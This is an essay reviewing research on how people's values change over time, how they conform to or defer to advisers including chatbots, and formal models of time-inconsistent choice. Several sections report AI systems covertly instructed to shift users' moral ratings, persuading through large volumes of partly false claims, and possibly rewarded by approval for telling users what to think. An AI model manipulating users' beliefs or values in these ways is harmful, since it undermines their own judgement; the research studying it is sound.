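Psychologists often measure basic values with Shalom Schwartz's scheme of ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for the people close to you), tradition, conformity and security. Long panel studies of these values are rare. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, only two earlier research projects had followed adults of all ages for more than a few years. One covered Germans over periods of 18 and 26 years.

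Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times between 2008 and 2020. Participants were aged 16 to 84 at the start. The researchers used an older questionnaire and matched it to nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition. They scored each value relative to the person's own average, so the scores show which values a person ranks above others, not how highly they rate values overall.

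One way to measure change is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's positions in two years. For security, it would be 1 if people ranked in the same order in 2020 as in 2008, from those who cared most to those who cared least, and 0 if their 2008 positions were no guide to their 2020 positions. Over the twelve years, the correlation averaged 0.44 across the nine values, with a low of 0.38 for power and a high of 0.48 for self-direction.

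Much of the gap between the 2008–2020 correlation of 0.44 and a perfect correlation of 1 must come from careless answers, passing moods and vague questions, because the average correlation between 2008 and 2009 was already only 0.53. If real changes in values had caused all of that first year's shortfall, and had continued at the same pace, the correlation after twelve years would have been 0.53¹², or about 0.0005. If the first year's shortfall was all noise, the correlation between people's underlying values in 2008 and 2020 is 0.44/0.53, or about 0.83. This estimate is optimistic, since some real change probably happened in the first year. Even a correlation of 0.83 implies that people's values typically moved more than half as far as they typically differ from the average.

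| Generation | Years of birth | Average rank-order stability, 2008–2020 | Median correlation between a person's own orderings of the values | Hedonism score in 2008 | Stimulation score in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 1925–1945 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.08 | −1.23 |
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.49 | −0.79 |
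| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.60 | −0.38 |

The youngest people changed most. Among Millennials, the score for stimulation fell by about 0.05 a year. Over twelve years, the total drop was more than half the size of the initial gap between them and the oldest generation. Security, self-direction, universalism and benevolence became more important to them, and power became less important. In every generation, the average scores for hedonism, achievement and conformity stayed the same.

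Individuals' values can change even when the average stays the same. If one person's score rises from 4 to 6 and another's falls from 6 to 4, the average is 5 in both years. Hedonism had a rank-order stability of 0.43, about the same as the values whose averages moved, so individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

The sample may also make people look more stable than they are. Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered all seven times, about a quarter of the original panel, and people whose lives had changed drastically may have been more likely to drop out. The sample included only 106 Millennials, and the study measured stimulation with a single item, "an exciting life".

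### Whether changes of attitude last

When someone answers a survey question differently from last time, the change may be lasting or temporary. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) introduces a test to tell these apart. It uses data from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which questioned three groups of people three times each, two years apart, between 2006 and 2014.

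Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 2 the first time and 4 the second time. If changes last, the best guess for her third answer is 4. If she has a settled level and her answers scatter around it, the best guess is 3, the average of the two. Kiley and Vaisey estimated, for each of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour,

expected third answer = α + φβ · (second answer) + (1 − φ)β · (first answer)

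Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If φ is 1, only the second answer helps predict the third, so changes last. If φ is 0.5, both earlier answers are equally informative, as we would expect from people with settled attitudes.

Most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change. One higher value was 0.62, for a question about whether a woman pregnant after rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview. In fact 147 did, and Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 as evidence of lasting change.

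This count is probably too low, because some of the other 129 may also have changed for good. If lasting changers always repeat their new answer and half of the others do, 37 lasting changers and 220 others would give 37 + 110 = 147 repeated answers. But 37 people are only 1.6% of the sample.

Lasting change was more common on some subjects. All six questions about gay rights showed it, in years when many American politicians came out in favour of gay marriage. Churchgoing and party membership also showed it, perhaps because other people help to keep such changes going. The evidence for lasting change was strongest for confidence in the leadership of the executive branch, but mainly in the group whose interviews spanned the arrival of a new president. That is closer to a change in people's beliefs about the facts than to a change in what they value. On 22 questions, the amount of lasting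 change depended on age, and on most of these it was greater among people under about 30. After that age, it disappeared for some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, checked the result with another method. They fitted models of both processes to 536 sets of answers, one for each question in each group. Settled attitudes explained the answers better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%, with the rest undecided. Lasting change was the better explanation in all three groups for only three questions, none of them about values: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home and went to bars.

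These two studies are the best evidence against the idea that adults are constantly evolving. But they followed each person for only four years, and careless answers look just like temporary changes, which biases the 2020 test towards finding settled attitudes. That test would also miss a change that everyone shared, because α absorbs it.

Longer panels do find lasting change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), by the sociologist Philipp Lersch, used 428 measures from six panels in five countries, some of which had run for decades. A model in which each person changes at her own steady rate fitted best for 297 of the measures, and a model with no lasting change fitted best for 112. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard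 deviations over ten years. They combined these panels with the General Social Survey, for a total of 609 questions. After they set aside short-term fluctuations and errors, change within people accounted for a median of 9% of the remaining variation, and differences between people accounted for the rest.

The 9% may understate how much individuals changed. Suppose a panel questions people every year for eleven years, and everyone's score moves steadily by two points, half of them up and half down. Nobody is ever more than one point from their own average, and the mean squared distance from it is only 0.4. If people's averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance is 4, so change over time accounts for 0.4/4.4 of the variation, or 9%. Yet everyone has moved as far as people typically differ from the group average. The real movements were probably smaller than in this example,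 because lines fitted to a few noisy answers pick up some of the noise.

It is also hard to tell which individuals changed. *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey, 2025) breaks an average change into the share of people who changed, how far they moved, and how far upward moves outnumbered downward ones. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone rose by 0.1, that a tenth of people rose by 1, or that half of them moved by 1, 60% of those up and 40% down. The researchers simulated answers to three survey questions so that they knew who had changed. Even using the true rate and direction of change, they could identify from the answers only 36% to 61% of the people who had changed.

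### Change without anyone changing their mind

In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. A society can change this much even if individuals don't, because older people die and younger people with different views replace them.

For example, neither the old nor the young in the Netherlands changed their average score for hedonism in twelve years, but the young scored much higher. In a country with equal numbers from the four generations, the average in 2008 would have been (0.08 + 0.23 + 0.49 + 0.60)/4 = 0.35. If a new generation with the Millennials' score replaced the oldest one, the average would rise to 0.48. Someone who saw only the two averages might wrongly conclude that people care more about pleasure as they age.

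Replacement is slow, however, which limits how much change it can explain. Kiley and Vaisey attributed the growth in support for legalising marijuana mainly to replacement, in contrast to gay marriage, where many individuals had changed their minds. But Keskintürk and colleagues report that support for legalisation rose from about 35% in 2006 to nearly 60% in less than ten years. Suppose 10 of every 100 adults died in that time, all of them opponents, and 20 people came of age, all of them supporters. Support would then have reached 55 out of 110, or 50%. Since real deaths and birthdays were not so one-sided, many people must have changed their minds. Support also rose among people who were surveyed repeatedly. The 2020 test could easily have missed part of this rise, because many people shared the shift.

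### What people expect of themselves

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about past or future changes in themselves. In the study of values, participants rated how important Schwartz's ten values were to them, then rated them again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared the predictions of people of one age with the memories of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories, for example, covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported, although both predicted and reported change shrank with age.

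This compares a memory with a prediction, and either could be wrong. Someone who believes that she has grown up a lot since she was 30 may remember her younger self as more selfish than she really was. For personality traits, Quoidbach and colleagues compared their results with a separate American panel study that had tested people twice, about ten years apart. The changes measured in the panel were close to what Quoidbach's participants remembered and larger than what they predicted. The researchers had no such check for values. To settle the matter, researchers would have to record people's predictions about their values and test the same people ten years later.

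A sensible person might also predict no change because she doesn't know in which direction her values will move. If she is as likely to care more about tradition in ten years as less, her present score is her best guess, even if she is sure that it will change. This can't explain the results for tastes, because the researchers asked only whether people's favourites, such as their favourite music, would be the same in ten years or had been the same ten years earlier. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years earlier. People do seem to underestimate how much their tastes will change, but the evidence that they also underestimate changes in their values is weaker.

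### Which self should judge

Suppose a panel survey had measured the lawyer's values without error from age twenty-five to forty and found that they had changed. We still wouldn't know whether she had made a mistake at twenty-five or at forty.

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why this is difficult in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire. Every vampire you ask may be delighted with the change, but you can't know in advance what being a vampire is like, and the vampires are judging by values they acquired when they changed.

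At twenty-five, the lawyer assigns a utility of 8 to a life in law and 3 to a life in teaching. Suppose that she will come to assign 9 to whichever career she chooses and 2 to the other. Her utilities at twenty-five favour law. Her later utilities can't help her choose, because they will favour whichever career she has chosen.

Surveys can tell the lawyer how satisfied other people are who made the same choice, which is useful, especially if most former lawyers regret leaving. But if nearly everyone is satisfied with the life they chose, the surveys don't favour either choice, and high satisfaction may show only that people adapt. Paul suggests that the person instead ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. That question suits someone making her own decision, but it is less helpful to a machine deciding whether to remind the lawyer of the plans she made at twenty-five,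 because she may want to make the discovery at one age and regret it at another.

### Serving one person for decades

Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, argue that AI systems must adapt as people's values evolve, but also that people tend to return to their values after short-term compromises. The surveys suggest that AI systems should treat a return as more likely than a lasting change. Only about 37 of the 257 people who changed their answer on abortion, or one in seven, had changed it for good. Even among the 147 who gave the new answer again two years later, only about one in four had. For most of the rest of those 147, the first answer was probably the one that differed from their usual view.

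A machine given only those three answers couldn't tell these people apart, and getting the new answer a fourth time would hardly help. Answers from before the change would help more, because someone who gave the old answer five times in a row probably didn't give it by accident. So an assistant that kept only its user's latest preferences would discard the evidence it needs to tell whether she has changed. An assistant could also ask her why she now thinks differently, which the surveys did not do.

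Rare changes add up over a lifetime. If 1.6% of people permanently change their minds on this question every two years, and everyone is equally likely to, about 28% will have done so at least once after forty years. If the rate is 1% for each of a hundred such attitudes, the average person will change about one of them every two years. So a utility function learned when someone is thirty could still be a good guide at thirty-two but wrong about many things by seventy. The machine should be more willing to believe that a change is real when the user is twenty than when the user is older.

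These rates also come from people whose circumstances were mostly ordinary. Vaisey and Kiley warn that settled attitudes can still change permanently if circumstances do, and talking to an assistant every day might be such a change. The General Social Survey panels ended in 2014, so they can't show how much influence an assistant would have. Formal models can address what objective to give a machine whose user may change, partly because of the machine. The user could help by deciding in advance which changes the machine should accept and which it should question, but if Quoidbach and colleagues are right about values as well as tastes, she will allow for too few changes.

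## Studies of people taking tastes and moral views from others and from AI systems

A panel survey would not distinguish the son who took his view of his father's treatment from a priest from anyone else who had changed his mind. To test whether other people's views cause such changes, experimenters vary what participants hear and compare the judgments they make afterwards.

### Agreeing with a group

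In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that many people misjudged the length of a line after everyone else in the room had misjudged it. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes a similar, later experiment by Kundu and Cummins, in which some participants judged moral dilemmas privately and others judged them in a group of confederates who were secretly working for the experimenters. People in the groups moved towards the confederates' judgments, both for permissible actions and for impermissible ones.

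How much people conform depends on the subject. In a study comparing several kinds of norm, people conformed most about social conventions and decency, and least about morality. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* cites an experiment by Goodmon and colleagues in which participants assessed three sanctions for sexual harassment and agreed to inappropriate ones 46% of the time. Some of them might have agreed without pressure, so the effect of pressure was probably smaller than that.

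Some participants may have agreed only to protect their reputations, in which case their answers are weak evidence of what they believe. In one experiment, people conformed to a majority that followed moral rules but not to one that judged actions by their consequences. Other research has found that judging by consequences harms a person's reputation.

Psychologists call a change that soon disappears public compliance, and one that lasts private acceptance. To tell them apart, experimenters ask again later. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children rated the attractiveness of faces again a day after seeing their peers' ratings. When peers had rated a face higher than the child had, the child's new rating was on average about 0.27 points higher than for faces on which they had agreed. Lower peer ratings made no difference, and the effect of higher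 ones only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that conformity effects typically fade within about three days.

The priest's influence might last longer, because the son trusts him and went to him for advice, while participants in conformity experiments mostly overhear strangers they will never meet again.

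### Moral advice from chatbots

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an early experiment on whether people follow moral advice from a chatbot. They used the trolley problem, which asks whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' judgments even when they knew that it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much it influenced them. The advice was inconsistent, so it cannot have led everyone towards the right answer.

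Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two studies with 1,925 participants and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. The advice had less influence on some decisions, especially those based on negative emotions, and advice to take a small reward immediately had no effect. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, who generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on moral rules rather than on the best overall outcome.

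These studies show that people follow the advice, but not why they do. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to find out why, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and the interests of others. They reasoned that people who defer would give more weight to an adviser who seems better, and would follow a recommendation without reasons as readily as one with reasons.

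In the first study, everyone read advice written by a language model, but some participants were told that a human philosopher had written it. Participants trusted the supposed philosopher more but followed the advice equally in both cases. In the second, participants first used a language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or irrelevant advice. They then all read the same prepared advice on a new dilemma, presented as if the model had just written it. The quality of the model's earlier advice made no difference to how much they followed the new advice. In the third, advice was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

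The participants were deferring by the second test but not by the first. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one response at a time, whenever the advice seems good enough. Another possibility is that a recommendation given without reasons prompts people to think of reasons themselves. Someone who reads "give your partner the last slice" can easily work out why, and she hasn't deferred if those reasons convince her.

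### Changing an answer and changing a value

A person may change her answer without changing her values, for example because she has learned a fact or wants to please the experimenter. If her values have changed, the new answer should last, and her answers to related questions should usually change too.

Teng and colleagues asked 53 people to rate the immorality of actions, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each participant then discussed four of these scenarios with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, average ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation, and to 6.8 by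 the follow-up. In the strict condition, which applied to only 26 of them, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings after neutral conversations hardly changed.

The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to move that way even without persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once, perhaps because of a passing mood, usually give a less extreme one next time. The first ratings averaged about 6.1. If second ratings were typically 65% as far from that average as first ones, 7.5 would fall to 7.0 and 3.2 would rise to 4.2 without any persuasion. The neutral conversations might not reveal this, because they covered both high and low ratings, and the opposite changes would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. A simpler safeguard would be to choose the direction of every argument at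 random, which they did only when the first rating was exactly 5.

Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished. These ratings changed less, and the modest overall shift in them disappeared within two weeks. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate judgment. But someone who had really come to think worse of nepotism would probably want it punished more severely. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a chatbot can change people's answers for two weeks than that it can change their values.

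Participants also found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them. But the researchers only asked how likeable and convincing each chatbot was, and participants could have noticed the attempt without finding that chatbot any more convincing than the other.

### How persuasive AI systems are

Much larger experiments have compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the policy, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was human. A comparison group chatted with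 an AI about something neutral.

| Persuader | Extra shift towards the policy, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 12.9 |

The debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, had chosen the policies themselves, and had spent about eight paid hours on research. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

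The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false.

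In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21p, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a seventh of the original shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it. The second possibility would matter much more for an assistant that serves one person for years.

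People can also change their minds about a policy without changing their values. A woman who cares about children's health may come to support a policy because an AI has made 37 claims about what the policy would do for children. She still wants what she wanted before, even if the claims are false and the AI has misled her about the facts. So these experiments show that AI systems can change what people believe and support, but they don't show how far AI systems can change what people care about.

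### Feeds and what people say they want

Most people encounter others' opinions less deliberately than this. Social media platforms usually choose what to show by predicting what a user will click on, reply to or watch. They treat engagement as evidence of what the user wants, much as economists infer preferences from purchases.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, checked this assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order, without being told which list each came from. They valued the algorithm's tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but valued its political tweets less,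 by 0.18. Its political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and its selection left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed than with the chronological one. So users spend more time on a feed whose political content they say they don't want. One explanation, which researchers have modelled formally, is a conflict between an impulsive self and a reflective one.

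Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based instead on what people say they want, by picking the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant most wanted to see. This feed was happier and less angry. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A platform that followed stated preferences might therefore shelter people from views that could change their minds.

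Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last. In an experiment published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues looked for longer-term effects by changing how Facebook and Instagram ranked some users' feeds. They found no significant effect on hostility between political camps over up to three months. In a related experiment, removing reshared posts from feeds had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions. These results don't show that ranking is harmless, because the experiments could not detect its influence on what people write. They changed what some users saw while everyone else kept writing for the old algorithm. Other ways of ranking might also have different effects.

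### Deference in real conversations

Experimenters decide what participants will discuss, so their results don't show how often people ask an AI to make moral judgments for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such requests in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read and classify the conversations.

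Two of the categories concern deference. "Value judgment distortion potential" arises when users delegate moral judgments to the AI, so that its values might override their own. "Authority projection" occurs when users treat the AI's guidance as superior or definitive.

| Level | Value judgment distortion potential | Authority projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values | She treats it as a tool or an equal |
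| Mild | She occasionally asks its opinion | She calls it the expert on some subject |
| Moderate | She regularly asks it what is right or wrong | She regularly ranks its judgment above her own |
| Severe | She systematically hands over moral judgments | She submits to it completely |

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic found severe potential for value judgment distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, that would be about 48,000 a day. The Biggish, another news site, gives a rate of 1 in 3,900 for severe authority projection. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, including false beliefs and actions that don't fit the user's values, was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

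In the conversations classed as moderate or severe for value judgments, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often gave a verdict on someone based only on the user's account, and users rarely objected.

These are rates of potential distortion. The researchers found no case in that week's conversations where a user's value judgment had actually become distorted, but they could only have found one if the user had recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The figures would not include a woman who leaves her husband on Claude's advice and regrets it a year later, or one who never realises that the judgment wasn't hers.

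The definition also assumes that users already have values. Sharma and colleagues call a judgment distorted if it is inauthentic to the person's values, by which they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences. The definition works if an AI talks someone who has always valued loyalty into betraying a friend. It is harder to apply to the emigrant who has not yet decided how much freedom matters to her. If an AI persuades her that freedom matters most, it may have settled a question she wanted to settle herself, but it hasn't overridden a value she already had.

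Using a model to classify conversations adds further uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would pass it on any set of conversations of which fewer than 5% were severe. Small error rates also matter more when severe cases are rare. A rate of 1 in 2,100 means 476 conversations in every million. If the model wrongly called just 1 conversation in 5,000 severe, about 200 of those 476 would be mistakes. The model sometimes flagged people for submitting to Claude when they were ordering Claude to call them "Master". The method could also miss cases, since a first filter discarded a little over 10% of the conversations that it should have kept.

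Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Training a system to win approval may therefore reward it for telling people what to think. This would be one source of an influence incentive, which is a gain to the system from changing what its user wants. But we would also expect this approval if most of these people had received good advice.

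### What each kind of study can establish

To measure how much AI systems change people's values, we would need to know how often people consult them about moral questions, how much each conversation changes people's views, and how much of that change lasts. No single study measured all three. Conversation logs are the best source for how often people ask, because they record what people ask outside of a study. But we can't tell from logs what the same people would have thought without the AI. For example, someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband may already have decided to leave.

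Trials can answer the second question because researchers randomly assign the arguments participants hear. But the participants are paid to have a conversation they did not seek, usually with a system instructed to persuade them. An ordinary assistant may be less persuasive because it has no such instructions, or more persuasive because its user trusts it. Field experiments on social media feeds use random assignment while people follow their normal habits, but so far they have mostly measured political attitudes over a few months.

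We can't fill the gap by multiplying the results together. Suppose someone discusses the same issue with an AI every month, and each conversation leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points. After a year, she will have moved nearly 23 points if the shifts add up, but only about 2 if each conversation just renews the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. Researchers could study it by giving some people an assistant that offers moral verdicts and others one that only asks questions, then testing their values privately a year later.

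### When deference is reasonable

None of this shows that people are wrong to take advice. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not harmful in itself, citing children who follow their parents' guidance and patients who treat doctors as authorities. Landes and colleagues point out that most of us believe physicists about unfamiliar states of matter without checking.

The son may have a similar reason to trust his priest. Suppose that he judges yes-or-no questions about treatment correctly 60% of the time and the priest does so 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the priest is

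0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

So he will be right more often if he defers, even if he can't follow the priest's reasoning. This assumes that moral questions have correct answers and that one person can know them better than another. Philosophers disagree about whether moral testimony works this way. Many object to moral deference even when the adviser is reliable, because the person who defers doesn't come to understand why the answer is right.

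The argument depends on how good the adviser is. If the priest were right only half the time, he would be right in just 40% of their disagreements, and the son should trust himself. To defer reasonably, people therefore need to tell good advisers from bad ones, and the experiments suggest that they are not very good at this with AI. Landes and colleagues found that participants followed a model that had just given them irrelevant advice as readily as one that had advised them well. Participants did seem to resist absurd reasons, so they were not following blindly, but an unreliable adviser can usually avoid sounding absurd. Following advice does not always help, either. Sharma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily followed an AI's personal advice but that doing so did not improve their well-being.

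Asking a second adviser helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. The son can compare his priest's view with his sister's. If he asks a chatbot instead of his priest, and his sister has asked the same chatbot, he learns very little from her agreement.

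## Formal models of people whose plans conflict over time

Economists who model the runner with the alarm clock usually keep her utility function fixed and change the weights she gives to different dates. They mostly use one of two formulas for the weight on something d days away:

hyperbolic: D(d) = 1 / (1 + kd)

present bias: D(0) = 1, and D(d) = β · δ^d for every later day

In the hyperbolic formula, k sets how steeply the weights fall. In the present-bias formula, δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β further reduces the weight of everything except today. In this section, β always means present bias, not the unrelated β of Boltzmann rationality.

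Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting can differ in when a person abandons a plan. Suppose a task takes 7 units of effort and gives a benefit of 10 the next day. With k = 1, a hyperbolic discounter values the task at −7/3 + 10/4 = +0.17 two days ahead and at −7/2 + 10/3 = −0.17 one day ahead, so she drops the plan the day before. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 values it at 0.5 × (10 − 7) = 1.5 on every earlier day and drops the plan only on the day of the task.

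### A gym membership

Suppose a woman has β = 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ = 1. Exercise takes effort with a utility of −6 on the day and brings a benefit of +10 the day after. On Sunday, she values a session on Tuesday at 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2. On Tuesday, she values it at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, because the effort is now immediate and β no longer discounts it.

Suppose that on Sunday a gym offers her entry on Tuesday for a fee of 1. If she is naive, she expects to go, so she values the offer at 2 − 1 = 1 and pays. On Tuesday she stays at home and loses the fee. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she will stay at home, so she declines the offer.

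Now suppose the gym also sells a contract that includes entry but fines her 3 if she doesn't turn up. If she has signed it, going on Tuesday is worth −1 to her and staying at home is worth −3, so she will go. The sophisticated woman would pay up to 2 for the contract on Sunday. The naive woman won't pay anything extra for the fine, because she thinks she will go anyway. But she might sign if the contract costs the same as ordinary entry, since she doesn't expect to pay the fine. The contract would then help her as much as it helps the sophisticated woman.

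An observer who assumes that both women are consistent, and that they don't discount over a few days, will misread them. The naive woman's absence on Tuesday implies that exercise is worth less than 6 to her, but her purchase on Sunday implies that it is worth more than 7. To reconcile the two, the observer has to treat one of her choices as a mistake, suppose that she learned something on Monday, or assume that she values gym membership for its own sake. The sophisticated woman never buys entry, so the observer will conclude that she doesn't care much for exercise and will stop suggesting it. If she then pays extra for the contract with the fine, he won't be able to explain why, because a consistent person has no reason to pay for a penalty on one of her own options.

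The sophisticated woman follows advice that Robert Strotz gave in the 1950s. *Variance strikes back* (2025), a mathematical paper on games between time-inconsistent players, recounts the two strategies he described for someone who knows that her future selves will disagree with her. She can commit herself in advance, as with the contract, or she can choose "the best plan among those that (they) will actually follow". Without the contract, the best such plan is to stay at home and save the fee. Later economists, including Robert Pollak, treated the second strategy as a game in which each day's self makes one move and anticipates the moves of later selves.

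### Hyperbolic discounting without a conflict

Some people who discount hyperbolically may not be making a mistake. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who worries that a promised reward will fall through. If the daily risk is constant and she knows how high it is, she should discount exponentially. If she doesn't know how high it is, then for a standard family of beliefs about the risk she should discount hyperbolically, because the longer a promise has held, the more likely it is that the risk is low.

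The person who planned to wait for $110 in 31 days, and then took $100 on the thirtieth day, weighted a reward d days away by 1/(1 + 0.2d). Those weights are right for someone who expects a risk of about 20% a day that the promise will be broken, but is very unsure of that figure. If the promise has held for thirty days, though, she should put the risk at about 3% a day. The $110 is then worth about $107 to her, so she should wait as she planned. Uncertainty of this kind can explain why people who answer all the questions in one sitting are more patient about next month than about today, but not why someone abandons a plan, because what she learns while waiting gives her more reason to keep to it.

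*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) proposes another model without conflicting selves, and this one does cover abandoned plans. In it, a person's discount factor varies at random. On Sunday, the woman agrees that if she is impatient on Tuesday, she should stay at home. She buys the membership because she underestimates how often she will be impatient. She behaves like the naive woman, but she has only one self, and her mistake is about the odds. An assistant could help her by telling her how often she has gone in the past.

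### Inferring tastes, beliefs and bias together

An observer can avoid some of these misreadings by considering several explanations at once. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) describe a person by her beliefs, her preferences, whether she is consistent, naive or sophisticated, how steeply she discounts, and how noisy her choices are. Their algorithm calculates how probable her observed actions would be under each combination of these, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations are most likely.

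To predict what a person will do, the algorithm has to simulate how she predicts her own later choices. Naive and sophisticated people differ only in how they make this prediction. A naive person assumes that three steps from now she will still discount outcomes by their delay from today, while a sophisticated person knows that she will discount them by their delay from that later moment.

In the examples, people walk around a small grid looking for lunch, which they can get at a vegetarian café or either of two branches of a doughnut shop. The short route to the café passes the further branch. Each place gives one utility on arrival and another a step later, so doughnuts can be tempting and then regrettable. In an illustration with invented numbers, doughnuts bring 12 on arrival and −6 a step later, the café brings 4 and then 9, and k is 1.

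| Destination | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the further doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6 | 0.96 | – |
| Further doughnut shop | 7 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| Café by the short route | 9 | 1.22 | 2.8 |
| Café by the long route | 11 | 1.03 | – |

Alice, who is naive, sets off for the café by the short route but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows she would do the same, so she takes the long route.

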